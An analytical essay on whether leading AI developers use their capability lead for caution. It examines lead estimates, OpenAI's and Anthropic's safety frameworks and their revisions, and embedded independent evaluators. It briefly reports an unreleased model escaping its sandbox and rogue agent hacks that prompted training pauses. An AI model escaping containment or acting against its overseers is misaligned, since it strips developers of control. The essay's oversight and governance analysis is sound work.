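# Whether AI developers with a lead use it for caution

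## What a lead is and why it is defended in the name of safety

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They disclose little about how they train their newest models, partly because a rival that knew the method could copy the product. Some in the field also defend the secrecy on safety grounds. They argue that a company can stop to examine a dangerous model without being overtaken only if it is well ahead of its rivals.

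Whether developers with a lead have used it for caution is a factual question, with a record that starts in 2019. The answer matters because outside researchers can do little to check or improve a model when its developer keeps secret how it was made. The public gets more caution in return for that secrecy if leading companies slow down when they are ahead, but much of the safety argument for secrecy fails if they use the time to release sooner.

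A lead is the time the nearest rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. A developer uses part of its lead when it accepts a smaller one in exchange for something else, such as safety work. Caution means doing more for safety than the product itself requires, by delaying or restricting the product or by giving staff or computing power to safety work. This definition is hard to apply in practice because a chatbot that invents fewer facts, for example, is both safer and easier to sell.

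### From training to release

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns from a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers measure progress by the loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve. They can forecast the loss before training the full model. For GPT-4, OpenAI trained small models with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power and fitted a curve to the results, L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the computing power, L is the final loss, and c is the part of the loss that more computing power can't remove. The forecast for the full model was accurate, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), though some abilities remained hard to predict. A developer therefore has a fair idea of a model's strength before it pays for the run, so the earliest it can sensibly decide to wait is at the start of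 pretraining.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, described it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Reinforcement learning used to do less. OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pretraining and that reinforcement learning from human ratings hardly changed them.

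A company can also pause training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Pausing training need not delay the next product. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that new models would still come soon and that the pause would affect later releases, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

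Staff and outside evaluators then test the model for dangerous abilities and for ways around its safeguards. The time they have before release is the testing window. Many developers also have a safety framework, a written policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Under such a policy, a bad test result can oblige the company to hold the model back.

Internal deployment, the company's own use of a model, often begins before the public release. This stage has become more important because employees may use the new model for AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was becoming able to build the next generation of AI. A developer can therefore keep a model from customers for months while extending its lead. To slow its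 research as well, it would need something like a waiting period, a set time after training during which nobody may use the new model to improve later ones.

A release can be general or limited to chosen customers. Some safeguards only start to work at release. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers increasingly combine safeguards in training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring, so that the failure of one does less harm.

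### Ahead of whom

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, that gaps would widen between companies, between countries, and between proprietary and open models. People call each of these a lead, but the gaps matter for different reasons.

A lead over domestic rivals brings customers, investors and recruits. A lead over another country affects military and economic power, and whose laws govern the most capable systems. A lead over openly downloadable models is closer to a safety margin. Anyone can run a downloadable model and try to remove its safeguards, so this lead is roughly how long a dangerous ability stays only with companies that can refuse a request or close an account.

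A developer can fall behind its domestic competitors without its country losing ground. Aschenbrenner gave the example of security measures that slow a company's research by 10 percent. They may hurt that company against its American competitors, but he thought the United States would clearly be better off if every company accepted them. Amodei likewise argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time without them losing commercial advantage or the country losing its lead. Rivalry with China therefore justifies hiding methods from a domestic competitor only if whatever that competitor learns will leak abroad.

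Amodei has said that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). These figures simplify a good deal. In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei, Bauschard (2026) asked which capabilities a country is supposed to lead on, by how much and for how long.

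### The lead-preservation argument

The claim that secrecy serves safety by protecting a careful leader rests on four premises:

1. Secrecy lengthens the leader's lead.
2. A lead gives slack, meaning time the leader can lose without losing first place.
3. The leader spends that slack on caution.
4. The caution lowers the risk from AI.

The conclusion follows only if all three premises are true. The premises about secrecy and slack concern what a leader can do, while the third concerns what it chooses to do. A company with six spare months could just as well use them to train a bigger model or launch earlier. Only the third premise can be tested against the history of releases and delays since 2019, and the argument's proponents have said the least about it.

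Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, gave an early and careful version of this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). At the time, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. Bostrom asked what would happen if developers went further and released all their code and ideas as soon as they could. He expected that they would then share the same algorithms and differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them would be close to the front in the final stages before superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

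Bostrom argued that a leading AI developer loses the option of pausing when its rivals are close behind. Part of an AI's control system may be impossible to invent or install until the rest of the AI works. Inventing and installing it takes six months in his example. A team that pauses to do this may lose the lead to a less careful one, and the more teams there are near the front, the more likely it is that one will go ahead without safeguards. The leader also loses the option of running a safer but weaker system. If the safe version is a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable lead can accept the lower speed.

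Bostrom wrote that a frontrunner with enough slack *could* make such sacrifices, but he offered no evidence that it would. His defense of secrecy was also limited. He thought openness about safety techniques was "unambiguously good" so long as it did not spill over too far into other matters, and he welcomed openness about a developer's goals and governance. He allowed that early openness might do little harm even for code and algorithms, since the ideas would have spread anyway before the dangerous stage.

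In March 2023, OpenAI left GPT-4's size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method out of its technical report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The report does not rank these reasons, but Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". He said safety would be an important reason in the future, once models could easily do great harm.

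Sutskever's safety reason also differs from Bostrom's. Sutskever's is to keep dangerous methods out of other people's hands, which may do some good whatever the company does next. Bostrom's is to gain time, which does good only if the company uses the time well. Neither the sentence in the report nor Sutskever's remark is about time. On this evidence, OpenAI's secrecy in 2023 was mostly commercial, and its safety rationale concerned later models.

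Aschenbrenner linked secrecy, a lead and caution. He estimated that stealing the American companies' algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger, and he called for security on the level of a secret weapons programme. As evidence that secrecy can decide a race, he cited the physicist Enrico Fermi's reluctant agreement in 1940 not to publish his measurements on graphite. German physicists, misled by a faulty measurement of their own, turned to heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner says doomed their bomb project. The story supports the premise that secrecy lengthens a lead but not the premise about caution, because the American project did not slow down once it was ahead.

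Aschenbrenner made the safety half of his case in another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). He wrote that a healthy lead lets its holder "cash in" parts of it to get safety right. The holder might delay for six months during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, or give a large share of its computing power to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He contrasted a two-year lead with a two-month lead. If its rival keeps the same pace, a country that stops for six months would still be 18 months ahead in the first case but four months behind in the second. Aschenbrenner expected a country with only a two-month lead to race instead.

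But the lead he meant was the one democracies hold over China, and he thought only government help could protect it. When security calls for hard choices at the AI companies, he wrote, "startup attitudes and commercial interests prevail over the national interest". If that is true, there is reason to doubt that the same companies would give up months of lead for safety. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, found him more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and predicting how whoever holds the lead will behave is more like predicting politics.

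Bostrom and Aschenbrenner both described the leader using its lead late, close to superintelligence. A company that hurries today can therefore say that it is saving its lead for when caution matters most. Amodei's September essay gives this defence some support for the early years but undermines it for the present. He argued that slowing down in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of stronger ones. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a leader's hurry in 2023 is fairly weak evidence of how it would act when caution matters most, but hurry in 2026 is strong evidence.

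### A lead as influence

Amodei's own case for being ahead rests more on setting an example than on gaining time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he described a "Race to the Top" in which one company shows that responsible practices are workable and market pressure makes others copy them. His main illustration is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reported that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He said that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. This approach works through companies publishing their safety methods.

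Amodei then conceded that although the leading company can pull others upward with more force, "being ahead also accelerates the field". The argument for preserving a lead leaves this out. A leader that speeds up to stay in front may keep the same distance from its rivals and still bring the dangerous stage closer, leaving the world less time to prepare.

How much this counts against Anthropic depends on how much of the upward pull requires being first. Amodei said that the pull also works, less powerfully, for a company that is not leading. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if a company can set an example from second place, the example is a weak reason to race for first. He thinks Anthropic induces others to race toward both superintelligence and better practice, and that its idea of good practice is still "woefully inadequate".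 Karpf (2026), responding to the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, drew attention to motive, noting that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow and was preparing to sell its shares to the public.

Amodei answers such doubts by pointing to Anthropic's conduct. He wrote that the company has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz looked at the same history and thought that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes does not.

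## How to measure whether a lead was spent on safety

A company that releases a model late has not necessarily given up part of its lead for safety, as Amodei says Anthropic has often done. An outsider would need to know four more things:

1. Did the company have a lead? A developer that is level with its rivals, or behind them, has nothing to give up.
2. Did it know? Developers can test their own unreleased models but not their rivals'. A company that wrongly believes it is behind may hurry when it has time to spare.
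3. What would it have done otherwise? A six-week delay costs nothing if the model would have been six weeks late anyway.
4. What did it do with the time?

The last point came up when two companies paused some of their training in summer 2026. In an interview for Nolan (2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called the pauses a good first step, but he wanted companies to use the extra time to build serious preventative controls, which he thought were still missing.

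### Estimating the lead

Most published estimates of a lead's length rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The analyst takes the follower's present score and looks up when the leader first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to open-weight models, which anyone can download. On December 3, 2026, the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

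The gaps between the leading American companies change quickly. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, so neither company had a lead by this measure. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same publication that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. These results fit Amodei's November estimate of a few months.

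A lead measured in points is hard to convert into months. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points in early 2026, or about four months at the time. Anthropic's Fable models gained as much in about ten weeks that autumn.

Insiders also judge leads by which tools they choose for their own work. In mid-2026, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* described Anthropic's Claude Code as the almost undisputed leader among coding tools until OpenAI narrowed the gap and many insiders began to switch back. People who use the tools all day may notice strengths that benchmarks miss. But their choices also reflect features and habit, and they can't try a rival's unreleased model either.

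For open-weight models, there are enough estimates to compare. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested hacking ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can finish, using data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

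| What was compared | Lag of open-weight models | Date of estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index | 3 months | December 2026 | Raschka |
| General index, average since January | 4 months | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Length of task | 4.4 months | September 2026 | Mozilla |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 | AISI |
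| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |

Some of the spread is probably real, since a developer can keep up in one skill and fall behind in another. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, warned in his newsletter Interconnects AI that an average can hide a large difference between two models on a single test. He expected open models to stay close in coding, where public data is plentiful and a computer can check the answers.

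Training aimed at the tests probably explains some of it too. In another issue of Interconnects AI, Lambert argued that Chinese companies can keep up wherever someone can build a training task that copies or resembles a test in the Artificial Analysis index. Consistent with this, *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose data developers can't see.

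A lag also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. A figure for one day, like Raschka's, can therefore differ a good deal from an average over several months.

Nearly all these estimates also depend on release dates, and Raschka noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This is a serious problem for judging caution, because if a leader holds a finished model back for two months, its lead looks two months shorter than it is.

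A lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, while a lead is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if both advance at the same speed. In Mozilla's figures, the length of task that models can finish doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. A lag of 4.4 months is 4.4 / 5.5 = 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models can finish tasks about 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as long. If those trends hold, open models would need 0.8 × 3.9 = 3.1 months to reach that level, so the lead is about three months.

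### Five indicators of caution

Holding time is the time from when a model is ready to use until its general release. The release date is public, but the company decides when to call a model ready and whether to tell anyone. One developer may count from the first version that works and another from the end of the last safety test, so their figures would not be comparable. Employees may also use the model for research before its release.

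The testing window is better evidence of what the company did with a delay, but its length is a poor guide to the quality of the testing. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside testers have had early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, some also received versions with fewer safeguards, and several could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Testers may learn more in a week with that access than in a month without it. But an early version may behave differently from the one customers get.

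It also matters whether a bad result could still change anything. OpenAI reported that outside criticism changed how it tested its open-weight gpt-oss models. Before release, it retrained the models to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with them, and it revised this method after outside reviewers examined it over several weeks. The public may not hear about less flattering cases, because OpenAI's contracts required testers to get its written approval before publishing.

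A delay to training comes closer to measuring lost research time, since it can hold up later models too. But a frontier developer runs many training jobs and experiments at once, so if it stops one, it can move the computers and staff to another. Nolan reported pauses of several weeks at Anthropic and two weeks at OpenAI in summer 2026. Both companies paused only some of their training, so the number of weeks alone does not measure how much work stopped.

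The share of staff and computing power given to safety would be better evidence, because it is a continuing expense that could have gone to products. Outsiders rarely have the figures. Nolan also reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. That looks like a real sacrifice, but outsiders can't calculate the share without the total number of engineers. Better security also helps protect the company's lead by protecting its secrets. Outsiders have even less information about computing power. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes information about the company's computing power and training as commercially sensitive. Even with full accounts, someone would have to decide whether making a model follow instructions better counts as safety work or product work.

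Many developers also publish a safety report with a new model. A missing or thin report at launch may mean the company was in a hurry. A complete report shows that staff ran the tests and wrote them up, but not that a bad result would have stopped the launch. The company also chooses what to publish, which makes outside ratings of companies less reliable the more they depend on these reports.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is a useful example because outsiders read both the public version and a private one. In public, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor was above two. The public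 wording was consistent with the private estimate but left out most of the uncertainty.

### Other reasons for a delay

A developer short of computing power may hold back a model because it can't serve enough customers. If so, we would expect limits on its existing products and a release soon after new computers arrive. The model may also not be good enough to sell. In that case, changes during the delay should mostly affect speed, reliability or price, though reliability is hard to classify because improving it can also make a model safer.

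A company that waits because a government ordered it to would have waited with or without a lead, so the delay is evidence about the government's caution rather than the company's. Public orders are easier to identify than private pressure. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic is sometimes forced into a choice, right or wrong, in ways that are not obvious.

Publicity is another possible motive. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced their pauses, both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations around a trillion dollars. Nolan wrote that they appeared to be competing over which could show more concern for safety without losing customers. Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. This doesn't prove that the pauses were for show, but a widely announced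 pause is weaker evidence of caution when the developer gives up little by pausing than when it gives up a lot.

Motives are often mixed, and a delay caused by a shortage of computers can still give testers time to find a dangerous flaw. The reason for the delay hardly matters to that model's users, but the lead-preservation argument depends on the leader also choosing caution next time, when it may have plenty of computers and no government order.

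### A worked example

Suppose a company finishes a model on January 1, and its nearest rival will release an equally capable one on May 1, 120 days later. The leader had planned to release immediately, but it waits six weeks, until February 12, to repair its safeguards. Its researchers keep using the model during the delay.

Its release lead, the time during which customers can get this capability only from the leader, falls from 120 days to 78. The share given up is the delay divided by the original lead:

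42 / 120 = 35%

The result depends heavily on the estimate of the lead. The company gave up 47 percent of its lead if the lead was 90 days, but only 20 percent if it was 210 days. The calculation also assumes that the rival's date is fixed, but rivals can learn from a released model, for example by training on its answers (distillation). If the late release also sets the rival back by two weeks, the leader loses only 28 days of its lead, or 23 percent.

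The research lead is how far ahead the company is in building the next models. Let *d* be the length of the delay and *f* the speed of research during it, as a fraction of normal speed. The time lost is then:

(1 − *f*) × *d*

If research continues at full speed, *f* is 1 and the company loses no time. If the repairs take a tenth of the research effort and progress slows in proportion, *f* is 0.9. The loss is 0.1 × 42 = 4.2 days, or 3.5 percent of a 120-day research lead. The company might gain time, because computers that would have served customers can run experiments instead. It would lose the full 42 days only if all research stopped.

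So the company could truthfully announce that it had given up a third of its release lead, although its research lead had barely changed. The delay might still do a lot to reduce misuse, since criminals could not use the model for six weeks and would then face better safeguards. It would do much less to reduce the risk that AI inside the company improves AI faster than people can check it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) found a similar difference in a real case. He estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay to a pretraining run, with research continuing, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

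### Embedded evaluators

To find *f* for a real company, someone has to see what its researchers and computers did during the delay. This is one use for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with about the same access as an employee. In his September essay, Amodei called them the key to verifying any promise to slow down and committed Anthropic to admitting them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

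Embedded evaluators could in principle check a model's planned release date, the reason for a delay and the work done in the meantime, which outsiders otherwise have to guess. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to employees directly. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on September 18. It acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

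The choice of Accenture raised doubts about independence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic pays for the work and that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's Claude Code tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but did not yet exist.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team could publish its conclusions without a company veto, though Anthropic kept the right to remove sensitive information.

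These terms were a clear improvement on earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the earlier terms. They had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and the company could have blocked publication, although it removed nothing.

METR published its first results under the new terms on November 5, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could not have blocked METR from publishing this disagreement, which is some evidence that the arrangement works.

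The companion study covered research speed, which the worked example needs, but the public got much less evidence from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment on the point that matters most for the research lead, because Anthropic kept the evidence secret to protect that lead.

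By early December 2026, embedded evaluation had started at Anthropic but remained voluntary. The company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and was in early talks with others. It had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In his November essay, Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement. Karpf thinks Amodei's comparison with banking fails without legal backing, because bank supervisors have an effect only when the government can impose serious penalties.

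Even with a law, if each team of evaluators saw only one company, the team could learn what the developer did with its time and what it believed about its rivals, but not how large its lead really was. Someone would also have to see the rivals' unreleased models to know that.

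## What companies have promised to do with a lead

Outsiders can rarely see how a company weighs its lead against safety, but they can read its promises. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for what they will do when caution might make them lose ground to a rival. The rules are voluntary, and both companies have rewritten theirs. The exact wording matters because a promise to wait gives the public little protection if it lapses whenever a competitor comes close.

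### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's oldest promise of this kind is in its 2018 Charter, which sets out principles for building artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter left the details to later agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

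This promise applies when OpenAI is behind. It could still lead to caution, because a leader whose nearest rival has stopped competing can pause with less risk of being overtaken, whether or not it keeps its methods secret. But OpenAI does not promise in the Charter to slow down when it is ahead. It says only that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have enough influence, and that it expects safety and security concerns to make it publish less.

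OpenAI also kept the right to decide which rivals count as value-aligned, so if it trusted none of them, it would never have to step aside. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* nevertheless presents the clause as a reassurance, listing it with the cap on shareholders' returns as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, omits the promise in OpenAI's Charter to step aside. Altman expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This predicts cooperation but does not commit OpenAI to giving up its own project. Euronews (2026) interpreted the new principles as ending the Charter's promise. Its formal status is less clear, because Altman did not withdraw the Charter and it was still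 on OpenAI's website in June.

The omission fits Altman's broader argument, since he wants power over AI spread widely and the Charter clause would have combined two leading projects into one. But he also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, and the new principles include no explanation for the omission.

### Adjusting safeguards to a rival's

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with competition more directly. It covers risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and OpenAI promises not to release one without sufficient safeguards. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat. Examples include a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical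 systems without human help, and one that speeds up AI research so much that, for several months in a row, a generational improvement takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024.

When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it had no safeguards designed for Critical models. It promised to "halt further development" of any such model until it had specified some. The promise is strong on its face because it applies whether OpenAI is ahead or behind. It would also take effect at about the stage when Bostrom and Aschenbrenner wanted a leader to use its lead.

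A clause on "marginal risk" weakens it. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first confirm this rigorously, and it accepted further conditions:

- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must acknowledge the change publicly.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

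The reasoning is that strict safeguards at one company prevent less harm once people can get the same dangerous help from another. OpenAI cannot invoke the clause merely because it fears being overtaken. But if the rival weakens its safeguards again, OpenAI may weaken its own too, provided they stay somewhat stricter than the rival's and OpenAI still judges that it is adding little risk. Fortune (2025) reported the clause as meaning that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one.

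When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk other companies' models already pose. OpenAI can therefore give some weight to a rival's conduct without invoking the clause or announcing an adjustment.

Critics also questioned how much OpenAI had promised. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praised the framework's clearer structure but complained that OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards work. The post concluded that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

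OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Instead, it announced a rewrite on August 18, 2026, eleven days after determining that its Astra models might have Critical hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives safety reasons for the change. The company wanted one framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training and release. OpenAI did not mention competitors or say whether it would keep the adjustment clause.

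### From a fixed rule to a conditional one at Anthropic

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Firstpost later summarized the policy as requiring the company to pause or delay training more advanced models if their abilities exceeded its safety controls. Anthropic has since confirmed that its earlier commitments applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

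The rule was never quite absolute. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defended the new policy in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably. Commenters on the post at LessWrong disagreed about the original idea behind such policies. One quoted an early description in which companies would delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd to take this to mean "unless rivals don't delay". Anthropic could change the rule, but until it did, a competitor's progress did not exempt it from following the rule.

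Version 3 took effect on February 24, 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it expects to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping at least its existing protections against helping people make known chemical and biological weapons, and publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The more ambitious recommendations, which include strong arguments that very capable models are safe, are ones that Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. An appendix describes when competitors' positions create further duties:

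| Situation | Evidence required | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, are safe | Strong evidence that each can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
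| A competitor has a much better safeguard | Strong evidence that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic must therefore delay only if it judges that it is clearly ahead or that all its close competitors are safe. If even one close competitor is careless, Anthropic has no duty to wait. City AM reported in *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* that pauses would no longer apply if the company believed it was not in the lead. That is roughly right about its duties, but Anthropic must also delay when it is not ahead if it judges that all its close competitors are safe.

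It also understates what Anthropic may choose to do. In April, the company added to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it might still hold back a model in other circumstances and would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. The addition remains in version 3.4, the July edition. Anthropic called the April changes mostly clarifications, and they did not oblige it to do anything new.

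Of the commitments in these documents, Anthropic's duty to use a lead for caution comes closest to turning the lead-preservation argument into a promise, but it applies only while the lead is significant. Suppose Anthropic is seven months ahead and counts any lead above three months as significant. If its rivals keep their pace, it must wait at most four months, even if its case for safety is still weak by then. The policy doesn't specify a number of months, so Anthropic decides what counts as significant.

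The standards of evidence also favor going ahead. The duty begins only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" about its competitors, but it ends as soon as Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies and will have to use its judgment.

The promise also covers only "highly capable" models. In February, this meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. By July, a model qualified if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if overall AI progress had doubled in speed and AI's own contribution was a plausible cause. The doubling test is demanding. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year triples both computing power and algorithmic efficiency for a ninefold gain (3 × 3), so a year of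 doubled progress would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic also specified in July that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. A leader could therefore get a lot of help from AI in its research before it had to delay.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Kaplan told Time magazine it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged in February that such a situation had not arisen. Its fixed rule had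 not forced it to fall behind, but it dropped the rule because it thought one was likely to arise.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, gives another of the company's justifications for changing its policy. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level would trigger very costly protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. This is a good argument against a rule that the company enforces on itself, but the new policy creates a similar incentive, because Anthropic can escape a duty to delay by concluding that a rival is close.

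Anthropic's reporting and approval rules are a partial check on this. If Anthropic thinks the industry is creating a high level of risk and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other companies' models, its report must compare its capabilities and safeguards with theirs. If the comparison played a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Otherwise, only the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy need to approve it.

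In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treated the change as a matter of trust, writing that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, blamed the companies for the pressure they now cite. He told Axios, for *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to make their voluntary commitments law. Tegmark's argument answers part of Anthropic's case. Competition may make it hard for one company to keep a promise alone, but a company that expects this can ask for a law that binds its rivals too, as Amodei did later in 2026.

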